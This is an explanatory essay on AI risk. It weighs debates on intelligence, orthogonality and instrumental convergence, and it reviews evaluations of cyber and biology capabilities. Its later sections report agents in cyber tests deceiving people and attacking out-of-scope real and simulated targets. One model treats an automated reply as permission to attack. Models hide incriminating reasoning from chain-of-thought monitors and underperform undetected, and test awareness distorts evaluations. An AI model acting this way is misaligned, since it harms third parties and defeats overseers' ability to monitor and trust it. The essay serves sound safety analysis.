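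The argument from history is also incomplete. Tools made people powerful partly because the tools did nothing without them. Unlike a printing press, an AI system with internet access can use other tools. It can run software, send messages and pay people to do things, so technology can add to its power as well as ours. The AI Futures Project points out that even if no AI system ever surpassed the most brilliant people, developers could run many copies at many times human speed. If large organisations helped to make people powerful, thousands of copies working together might gain power in the same way.

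Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that an AI system can use only the tools people let it use. The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is close to the human level, and that they might work indefinitely if AI stayed there. But the project expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and go far beyond that level. It argues that ordinary computer security would then fail, because that security depends on knowing which programs you can trust and on attackers having limited resources. A spy agency can't rely on either condition, so it also has to check its own staff's loyalty.

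The two positions are closest here. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capability will keep rising, and they rely on people keeping up by using AI themselves. That works only if people can trust the AI that helps them. If the systems that monitor a dangerous AI share its harmful aims, adding more of them gives no protection. Limiting AI's power therefore doesn't remove the need for alignment, although it may mean only some systems have to be trustworthy.

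### One intelligence or many abilities

Oldenburg and colleagues trace some disagreements about AI risk to beliefs about what intelligence is. They distinguish intelligence realists from intelligence pluralists. Realists think a single universal process underlies all intelligence, and that scientists can discover it and rank systems by how closely each approximates it. Pluralists think there are many different processes, which make sense only in the settings where they developed.

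The desert ant, for example, finds its way home across featureless ground by keeping track of how far and in which direction it has walked. This method would work badly in a forest, where there are obstacles and landmarks are more useful. A realist would say that ants and people have different approximate solutions to the same problem, planning a path, while a pluralist would say that the problem is shared only in the observer's description.

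If a new AI model is better than the last at coding, biology and persuasion, a realist sees one ability rising and expects other skills to follow, including dangerous ones. For realists, the main risk is a superintelligence that can pursue its goals in every field. They tend to look for alignment methods that work in every setting, and to favour rules based on general capability, such as licences for the most capable models. A pluralist sees three separate improvements and asks what each will do in a particular setting. Pluralists tend to worry more about present harms, such as biased decisions in criminal courts, lost jobs and misinformation, and to favour separate rules for each use. Oldenburg and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act as an example of this approach, though the Act also contains rules for general-purpose models.

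On the pluralist view, intelligence is whatever helps a creature succeed in its own environment. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that nearly every surviving species would then be intelligent, so we learn very little by calling one intelligent. They suggest that other properties would be more useful, such as how dangerous a system is to others. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly replace intelligence with power.

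What someone believes about intelligence doesn't determine what they believe about AI risk. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the single scale and still expect AI to become far more capable than people. A pluralist can accept Carlsmith's three conditions, because the conditions require AI to outperform people only at some tasks. A realist can believe that AI will come close to the universal process and that people will keep AI under control. Oldenburg and colleagues allow for mixed positions, such as believing in one universal process but testing each field separately because nobody has a workable universal measure.

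Either kind of rule could leave gaps, whichever belief is right. Licences for highly capable models would not cover a weak system with dangerous access, such as control of a city's water supply. Rules for particular uses, such as those in hospitals and courts, might not cover an AI company that uses its best model internally to build the next one. The AI Futures Project expects the fastest gains in capability to come from this internal use.

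## Do dangerous capabilities rise with general capability?

Licences for the most generally capable models make sense if dangerous skills rise along with ordinary ones. Dangerous skills might be a by-product of general improvement, so that a model that gets better at reasoning and programming also gets better at breaking into computers, whether or not its developer wants it to. Or each dangerous skill might need its own data, training and conditions, in which case a model could improve a great deal without becoming more dangerous in a given field.

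These hypotheses apply Epoch AI's deep and contingent worlds to harmful skills. Both predict that newer models will score higher on tests of dangerous skills, because developers improve general capability and particular skills over the same years. If dangerous skills are by-products of general capability, models with the same general score should be about equally capable of harm, whoever made them. A jump in a dangerous skill should also come with a jump in the general score, even if nobody trained the model for that skill. If each skill needs its own work, models with the same general score could differ widely in how much harm they could do, and a dangerous skill could jump while the general score stayed on trend.

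### Cyber capability

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures cyber capability with time horizons like METR's. AISI's tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained computer systems. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at an 80 per cent success rate.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or nearly tripling each year. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth each year. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then performed well above both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether they are an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

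It is also unclear how far above the trends they are. The longest task in the collection takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so AISI can't tell how much longer a task would have to be before the model started failing. AISI also limited each model to 2.5 million tokens per task (a token is a piece of text about as long as a short word). Without that limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The February estimate is more robust, since it stays between 4.1 and 5 months when any single model is left out.

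We can roughly compare these doubling times with the Epoch Capabilities Index. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. If the same holds for cyber tasks, a doubling every 8 months corresponds to 7.5 points a year, and a doubling every 4.7 months to about 13. The index has risen by 14 to 16 points a year. So on the February estimate, cyber capability was growing at about the same pace as general capability, though its curve looks much steeper. The conversion is based on software tasks and a 50 per cent success rate, so it could easily be off by a few points. But it suggests that only the two models above the trend could be evidence of cyber capability growing faster than general capability.

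### A simulated attack on a network

Short tasks test one skill at a time, but a real attack requires many steps in a row. AISI therefore built simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it.

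According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. The later version also finished a second range, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

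The rise in the average from 16 to 22 looks much smaller than the rise from never finishing to finishing three times in ten. As with METR's longer tasks, small gains at each step multiply. If an attack has 32 steps and ends at the first failure, raising the success rate per step from 90 to 98 per cent raises the share of completed attacks from about 3 per cent to more than half. Steady general improvement can therefore produce a sudden rise in completed attacks, so such a rise is not evidence that the developer did anything special.

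The result also depends on the conditions of the test. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending the network, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but can't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The token budget matters too. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on the ranges, and the model's performance was still improving as it approached that limit.

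### How far ahead of trend was one model?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus responded to people alarmed by METR's latest time horizons and argued that Mythos Preview was less of a leap than it seemed. He pointed out that METR's tasks are all about software and that its best-known horizon requires only 50 per cent success. Citing a graph by the writer Ramez Naam, he said the model was "not actually far off trend" on the ECI, which covers more kinds of test.

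Marcus was denying that the model was an important step towards broad superintelligence, and a broad index is the right comparison for that claim. But we can't learn much from it about cyberattacks. Suppose a tenth of an index's tests measure cyber skills, and a model is seven months ahead of schedule on those and exactly on schedule on everything else. A simple average would put the model less than one month ahead.

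Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a separate index, using much the same method as for the ECI. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (90 per cent interval: 1 to 5 months).

If Marcus is right about the general index, a dangerous skill rose sharply while general capability stayed close to trend, as the second hypothesis predicts. But Anthropic's version of the index, which mixes public benchmarks with many internal ones, put the model nearly 6 points above the old trend line. At about 15 points a year, that is a lead of roughly five months, well inside Epoch AI's interval for cyber skills. By that measure, the model was about as far ahead in general capability as in cyber skills, which fits the first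 hypothesis. So which hypothesis fits better depends on which ordinary benchmarks we compare the cyber results with.

The lead also varied within cyber. An attacker has to find a weakness in a program and then develop an exploit, a way to take advantage of it. Epoch AI's cyber index mostly measures the second skill, at which Mythos Preview was clearly much better than GPT-5.5.

Mythos Preview's advantage at finding weaknesses is harder to establish. Anthropic gave the model to organisations so that they could repair the important software they maintain. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious weaknesses was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so the organisations were searching much harder than before. Earlier models might have found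 many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a piece of software that people had already checked heavily and scanned with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI suspects that the model's real advantages are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which weaknesses are serious.

### Training for cyber skills

Anthropic's account of how Mythos Preview acquired its skills supports the by-product hypothesis. Claw Times, a news site, quotes the company: "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." Anthropic called them "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". The same site, citing a blog by Anthropic's security testers, reports that Opus 4.6 produced working exploits for part of the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview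 produced 181.

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* goes further and states that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks. The word "explicitly" makes the quoted sentence a weaker claim. Learning to program includes a lot of practice finding and fixing bugs, and the weaknesses that let attackers in are often ordinary bugs. A developer can therefore teach a model much of what an attacker needs without giving it any exercises labelled "security". Outsiders can't inspect the training data, so they must rely on Anthropic's account of what it contained.

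Even if we accept the statement, it shows only that cyber skills can develop from closely related skills. An attack on a computer system mostly requires coding, reasoning and the ability to work alone for a long time, but these are a much smaller part of a chemist's laboratory work.

### Biology: knowledge tests

AISI asked people with doctorates or similar experience to answer difficult questions in their own fields. They got 38 per cent right in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. AISI reports that leading models now score far above the experts in biology and are catching up quickly in chemistry.

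Scores on such tests seem to rise with general scientific ability. In the four-skill analysis by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, questions on hazardous biology and chemistry depended on the same skill as GPQA and advanced mathematics. A developer who improves a model's scientific ability will therefore probably raise its score on these questions too, unless it takes steps to prevent this. So biology also fits the by-product hypothesis as far as knowledge is concerned.

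But AISI warns that a model needs far more than knowledge to support people's laboratory work as well as a researcher with a PhD can. AISI also tests models on writing laboratory procedures and working out why an experiment failed, and has seen considerable progress on both. Those tests are still done in text, whereas growing cells means handling them, noticing when they look unhealthy and keeping everything sterile for weeks.

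### Biology: novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners do practical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' safety filters were off, so refusals by those filters can't explain the results.

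The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which equipment and materials to use. The main measure was how many completed a core sequence of three tasks, which together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each person was in.

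| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Chance could easily produce the first difference. The second just misses the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the second difference was larger, at 79.7 per cent against 62.5, and met that standard. The AI group also succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI thus seems to have helped people start the tasks and make more progress, without increasing the number who finished.

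Participants gave the models mixed reviews. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in words. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the other group became more convinced that it would have helped. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong materials for assembling pieces of DNA. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to a model, but people who uploaded more pictures, or used the models more, did no better at growing cells.

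### What the trial can rule out

The trial makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely for beginners like these. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI probably didn't triple the success rate, but it could have doubled it or had no effect.

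On the core sequence, the trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate benefit. Its designers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish. Only nine people did, so the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would be a rise from 6.6 per cent to about 12 per cent. People who cite the result as proof that AI doesn't help beginners are therefore overstating it.

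The trial also doesn't show how much today's models would help, or how much AI would help a trained biologist, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. But the trial also left out some of the obstacles a real attacker would face. The organisers provided a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and divided the work into separate tasks, so we can't infer that one beginner in seventeen could produce a virus without that support.

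Despite the contrast with cyber, general improvement may have carried over to everything in biology that a model can do in text, leaving the physical work a person must do as the bottleneck. Cyberattacks often have no such bottleneck, because a model can carry out every step itself. In that case, the second hypothesis is right about the conditions for harm, even if the first is right about the model's skills. Progress in laboratory robots, or in software that guides a beginner by video, could then make existing knowledge much more dangerous without any rise in the general score.

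### One model and several thresholds

AI developers set thresholds for particular dangers and judge whether each new model has crossed them. Anthropic's judgements on Mythos Preview in April 2026 show how much one model's status can differ between thresholds.

| Danger | What the threshold describes | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by the model | People rely heavily on the model, and it has access to sensitive systems and some ability to act alone and deceive | Applies, as it did to some earlier models |
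| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Hard to be confident; Anthropic applies strong safeguards |
| New weapons far worse than past catastrophes | Significant help to, for example, a team of experts with moderate resources | Not crossed |
| Automated research | Two years of AI progress in one | Not crossed, but with less confidence than for any earlier model |

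Cyberattacks were the main reason Anthropic withheld the model from general release, but they are not in the table. Anthropic made that decision separately and says its policy on these thresholds didn't require it to withhold the model. With a single threshold for general capability, Anthropic would have had to treat all these dangers alike.

The fact that models reach the thresholds at different times does not by itself show that the dangers have separate causes, because some thresholds are higher than others. Helping an expert team to invent a new weapon is harder than helping a student to make a known one, so a single rising ability would cross the lower threshold first. There would be better evidence for separate causes if one developer's model crossed the cyber threshold before the biology one and another's crossed them in the opposite order, provided that both developers defined the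 thresholds in the same way.

Individual test results are more informative. Mythos Preview improved on older models in several fields at once, which fits the by-product hypothesis. It was the first model to nearly match leading experts in a test of designing biological sequences, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine learning project, compared with two for Opus 4.6.

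On one biology test, though, it did worse than both Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6. The test measures whether a model can get around the safety checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Anthropic reports the best score from several versions of the model, so the low result doesn't come from testing a single weak version. One exception doesn't disprove a general tendency, but it shows that a higher general score doesn't guarantee a higher score on every test of dangerous capabilities.

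The model's remaining weaknesses were also similar across fields. Biologists found it very good at combining published research but poor at judging which plans were feasible, and said it tended to make designs too complicated. The outside testers who set the machine learning project likewise found that it judged its own ideas badly and didn't test them enough. If poor judgement is keeping the model below both of the higher thresholds, better judgement could push it towards both at once. Forecasters who treat the two dangers as independent would then underestimate the chance of both arriving together.

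### How far behind are open models?

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone can run it and remove its safeguards. AISI compared one open-weight model with the leading closed models and found it was 4 to 7 months behind in cyber capability. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

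The delay before open models catch up in cyber may not apply to capabilities relevant to biological weapons. We could expect the same delay only if both skills closely followed general capability. AISI's result gives a reason to doubt that, because the gap varied even within cyber. On short tasks the open model was about level with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but on the longer simulated attacks it was closer to Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

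The gap in biology could be longer or shorter than either figure. A developer that trains mainly on computer code may produce a model that nearly matches the leaders at hacking but is years behind them in biology. Another might remove hazardous biology from its training data but keep the code. Measuring how far the same open models lag in each field would test the two hypotheses, because if dangerous capabilities are by-products of general capability, they should all lag by about the same amount. AISI studied more than 30 leading systems over two years, in fields including cyber, chemistry and biology, so it may already have some of the data.

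## Does dangerous behaviour follow from greater capability?

An AI system that is capable of serious harm may never cause any. To do so, it must also tend to use the capability harmfully, have the opportunity, and not be stopped. The tendency can come from the system itself or from its users, because a system that follows every instruction will also follow instructions from criminals.

### Four steps from capability to harm

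Suppose a company plans to run an AI agent for a year, and a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that the agent will break into another organisation's network. The forecaster gives each of the four steps a probability, assuming that the earlier steps have happened, and multiplies the probabilities. The table shows invented figures for this year's model and three versions of next year's.

| Step | This year | Next year: only capability changes | Next year: better training too | Next year: more access and weaker monitoring too |
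|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can do it | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| It tends to do it | 10% | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| It has the opportunity | 40% | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Nobody stops it | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| **Chance of harm** | **0.5%** | **1%** | **0.2%** | **4%** |

A forecaster who changes only the probability of the first step, that the agent is able to break in, doubles the estimate from 0.5 to 1 per cent. This is five times too high if the developer also improves the agent's training, and four times too low if the company gives the agent more access and watches it less. Once the agent is certain to be able to break in, the first probability can't rise, so the estimate stays at 1 per cent even if the company later removes every restriction.

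Capability can also change the other three steps. A more capable agent may find an opening its operators overlooked, or hide what it is doing from them. The operators may give it more access because it works well, or restrict it because they fear it. A forecaster can't predict which of these will happen from the agent's capability alone.

### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that even a superintelligent system could have almost any final goal (a goal it pursues for its own sake). He calls this the orthogonality thesis, and argues that because of it we can't count on a sufficiently intelligent system also being wise and kind. If such a system were wise and kind, as some people hope, the second step would be very unlikely.

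Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. He illustrates this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future suffering on every day except Tuesdays. The man would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit calls this preference irrational, but the man could still be very good at arranging for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays.

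Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a system that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also notes that the thesis is only about which combinations are possible. It doesn't cover which goals developers are likely to produce, or how hard it would be to give a system good ones. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could physically exist. This is also a claim about possibility, so a forecaster can't use either version to estimate the probability of the second step.

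### Useful means for many goals

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, says more about behaviour. He lists five things that agents with very different goals have reason to seek:

- **Survival.** An agent that still exists tomorrow can keep working towards its goal.
- **Keeping the same goal.** If someone changes an agent's goal, the agent will stop working towards the old one.
- **Better thinking.** Knowledge and intelligence usually lead to better decisions.
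- **Better technology.** It lets an agent get more out of what it has.
- **Resources.** Matter, energy and computing power are useful for most projects.

Even a modest goal can lead an agent to seek a lot of resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that it had counted correctly. Each check would help less than the last, but the agent would keep going if checking had no downside and nothing else would serve its goal better.

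These reasons also have exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advice may not need to become more intelligent. An agent might change its own goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain. An agent that lacks easy ways to gather resources, or faces equally powerful rivals, may not find expansion worthwhile.

Orthogonality separates goals from capability, but instrumental convergence partly reconnects behaviour to capability. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be better at recognising what would help them, so the same goal could become more dangerous as the agent grows more capable. He also warns that an agent might cooperate with people only while cooperation serves its goal. Years of good behaviour would then be weak evidence of what it would do once it could succeed without us.

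### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. They set out the case as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

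Müller and Cannon accept both premises if each is about a different kind of intelligence. The first premise is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The second premise is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal. But the conclusion follows only if both premises are about the same kind, and Müller and Cannon argue that one premise then becomes doubtful.

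People can think about their goals and change them, sometimes for moral reasons. If both premises are about general intelligence, a system that far exceeds people in almost every field should be able to do this too. We would then need a new argument to show that it could keep any goal, no matter what it is.

If both premises are instead about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. Programs already play the board game Go far better than people, but they threaten nobody because they evaluate only moves on the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to reason about things outside the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can realise this wouldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

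Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent system that wants paperclips could consider whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal. But its only standard for comparing the two goals would be the number of paperclips each would produce. Switching goals would normally lead to fewer paperclips, so it would keep its goal.

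In Häggström's view, a system whose goal is to make paperclips could understand the sentence "killing all humans is bad" and still reject it. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. If "bad" means "leads to fewer paperclips", the system may reject the claim about killing for the same reason. Häggström does describe one case in which the system would change its goal. A more powerful AI could threaten to destroy every paperclip if it refused and promise a mountain of paperclips if it agreed.

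Häggström's reply assumes that there is no objective morality that would move the system, and he admits that this makes part of his argument circular. The argument for AI risk would fail if three things were true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Häggström doubts that all three are true but gives the possibility some weight, which lowers the risk without removing it. Even if all three were true, people might not be safe. If the true morality were to maximise pleasure, a superintelligent system might replace us with something that feels more pleasure.

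Müller and Cannon consider the opposite assumption, that no goal is better than any other and there is nothing to discover by reflecting. They object that people who warn of human extinction could then call it a "risk" only by their own ethics, and couldn't discuss it with anyone who disagreed. Häggström calls this a straw man because he is sceptical of objective morality and still debates ethics almost every day.

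Both sides make assumptions about how the system works. Häggström assumes that it has one clear final goal and judges everything by it, which may not be true of a language model whose behaviour comes from training on many tasks. Müller and Cannon show that a general intelligence could reflect on its goals, but not that it would end up with good ones. People also reflect on their goals, and some still choose terrible ones. The risk argument also doesn't require that *any* goal can go with any level of intelligence, since one powerful system with a harmful goal would be enough.

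Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable instrumental system could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. So the dispute is mainly about superintelligence, and to assess nearer dangers, we have to look at how AI systems behave.

### Consistent errors and erratic ones

Instrumental convergence is about agents that pursue a goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether AI models' mistakes look like the work of such an agent. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

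error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, and variance is the inconsistent part. A model that picks the same wrong answer every time has high bias, while one that picks a different wrong answer each time has high variance. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the total error that comes from variance.

A model can become more incoherent on this measure while becoming more reliable. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a large model has 0.05 for both. The total error falls from 0.40 to 0.10 and the variance halves, but variance's share of the error rises from 25 to 50 per cent.

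The tests included science questions, programming tasks and multiple-choice questions about AI safety. On all of them, errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This might have been because hard questions need more reasoning. Hägele and colleagues therefore also compared long and short answers to the same question. The long answers were still more incoherent, although they were about as accurate.

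This doesn't show that reasoning for longer causes incoherence, because a model may write more when it is confused. When Hägele and colleagues let models reason for longer, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

Hägele and colleagues studied capability by comparing models of different sizes from one family, Qwen3. The larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The comparison avoids differences between developers and uses the same questions throughout, but the largest model had only 32 billion parameters, and the researchers call size an imperfect stand-in for intelligence.

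The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Averaging several answers made the models more consistent, but an agent can't do this with actions it can't undo, such as deleting a company's files.

The conclusion goes further than the experiments in two ways. First, the tasks had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the training rewarded roughly the right things. They warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors could become the main kind of error as models improve. Second, variance between attempts doesn't rule out a purpose within each attempt. If an agent carries out a long, well-planned attack in three runs out of ten and works normally in the other seven, its behaviour varies a lot between runs, but the three attacks are not accidents.

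### Models that know they are in a test

Measurements of behaviour are less reliable if models act differently when they notice they are being tested. During one OpenAI training run, awareness of being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. The developer and basic design stayed the same, but the model became more capable through more training, so the rise could come from greater capability or from habits that this particular training rewarded.

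Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the tests it doesn't recognise as tests, and in none of the others. If it recognises 2 per cent of tests, testers measure a misbehaviour rate of 9.8 per cent. If it recognises 20.6 per cent, they measure 7.9 per cent. The model seems to have improved by about a fifth, although its behaviour outside tests hasn't changed. If it recognised 90 per cent, they would measure only 1 per cent, so the results will become much more misleading if awareness keeps rising.

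### Two developers' models in one test

In July 2026, AISI found that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions, including attempts to deceive people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2.

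The ratio of 17 to 2 exaggerates the difference, because Mythos 5 had more runs and most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. It is fairer to count runs. Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3 per cent). A difference this large would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time if the runs were independent, but they weren't, because one agent left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used.

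AISI also didn't match the two models for capability, and they come from different developers, who trained them differently. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions made the task appear unsolvable within the intended scope. If these mistakes affected one model more than the other, they could account for part of the gap. They can't explain every case, because some agents went out of scope even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

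The conditions made harm easier than in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. According to OpenAI, the agents' instructions did identify the networks that were in scope and name several systems that were not. But nobody had specifically told the agents not to deceive people.

In terms of the four steps, internet access gave the agents the opportunity, and people stopped the most serious attempts. A human reviewer rejected harmful code, and AISI found no resulting harm. It says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases, and that this depended on people being alert.

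AISI thinks the agents deceived people because this helped them complete the task. That fits instrumental convergence in a limited way, since deception can be useful to an agent that doesn't want to harm anyone. The effort also continued over many steps, so it is hard to call a random error. However, AISI can't be certain when the agents understood that they were affecting the real world, and its evidence is mixed.

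### One developer's successive models

AISI later compared three models in a simulation, all from OpenAI, so the results could not reflect differences between developers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on simulated targets outside the scope of the test, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2 per cent. AISI had again switched off the filters against cyberattacks.

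A completed attack requires both an attempt and the skill to succeed, so the apparent rise in dangerous behaviour with capability could reflect greater skill alone. If Sol and Astra had the same propensity to attack, and each made an attempt in 30 per cent of runs, these figures would mean that Sol succeeded in 21 per cent of its attempts and Astra in 97 per cent.

Astra is more skilled than Sol. In AISI's hardest simulated network, Astra reached the goal in every completed run, while Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). But skill probably isn't the whole explanation, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in unauthorised attack activities more often than the earlier models.

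Help Net Security reports that Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. After AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits clearer, Astra still occasionally completed an attack outside them. AISI says the main limitation of these results is that a model may notice it is in a simulation, and may then behave better or worse than it would elsewhere.

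OpenAI's own tests rank the two models the other way round. After its agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test in July, OpenAI built an evaluation to see whether models go beyond their authorised targets when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the public version's safeguards, Sol went beyond its authorised targets in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. Monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often for Astra as for Sol. This is a rate, so total misbehaviour could still rise. If people gave Astra three times as many tasks as Sol, monitors would flag about one and a half times as many cases of serious misbehaviour.

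The difference in capability between Sol and Astra was the same in both tests, so it alone can't explain why Astra did worse than Sol in AISI's simulation and better in OpenAI's. The tests used different situations, and a model may have learned to respect limits in some situations but not others. OpenAI also worked on Astra's alignment during training. If that work included situations like those in its tests, a score of zero would be weak evidence of how Astra behaves in unfamiliar ones. In Astra's system card, a safety report published with the model, OpenAI discusses how the tests relate to its training and acknowledges that a model's awareness of being tested limits the conclusions.

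Propensity may therefore be as uneven as capability. Calling one model "better aligned" than another raises the same weighting problem as calling it more intelligent, because someone has to decide how much each situation counts.

Astra's greater capability may also affect the last of the four steps. Developers monitor models partly by reading their chain of thought, the text in which they reason before acting. OpenAI found that Astra controls this text better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to do badly on purpose, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. These tests mostly measure what Astra can do when asked to evade monitoring, so they don't show that it tends to do so unprompted. But they show that a model can behave better on average while becoming harder to catch when it misbehaves.

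### Changing behaviour through research

Developers can also try to change a model's behaviour directly. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI systems working as researchers had reduced ten alignment failures. This suggests that behaviour can improve while AI advances, and that capable AI can help.

To separate behaviour from capability, we would need to compare each model's scores on ordinary tests before and after the change. If the scores stayed the same while failures became rarer, the researchers changed propensity alone. If the scores fell, the model may have caused less trouble because it could do less. For example, a model that refuses every task involving a network would avoid attacking networks but be useless for maintaining them. If the scores rose, the extra training may have improved both behaviour and capability, so we couldn't conclude that one improvement caused the other.

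### A release that depended on behaviour

OpenAI's decisions in autumn 2026 show the difference between capability and propensity. In September, the company released GPT-6 Astra even though it had judged that the model reached "Critical", a level of cyber capability at which a model can attack well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded to this capability with stronger safeguards and more monitoring.

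Later that month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to concerns that safeguards might not contain such behaviour in future models.

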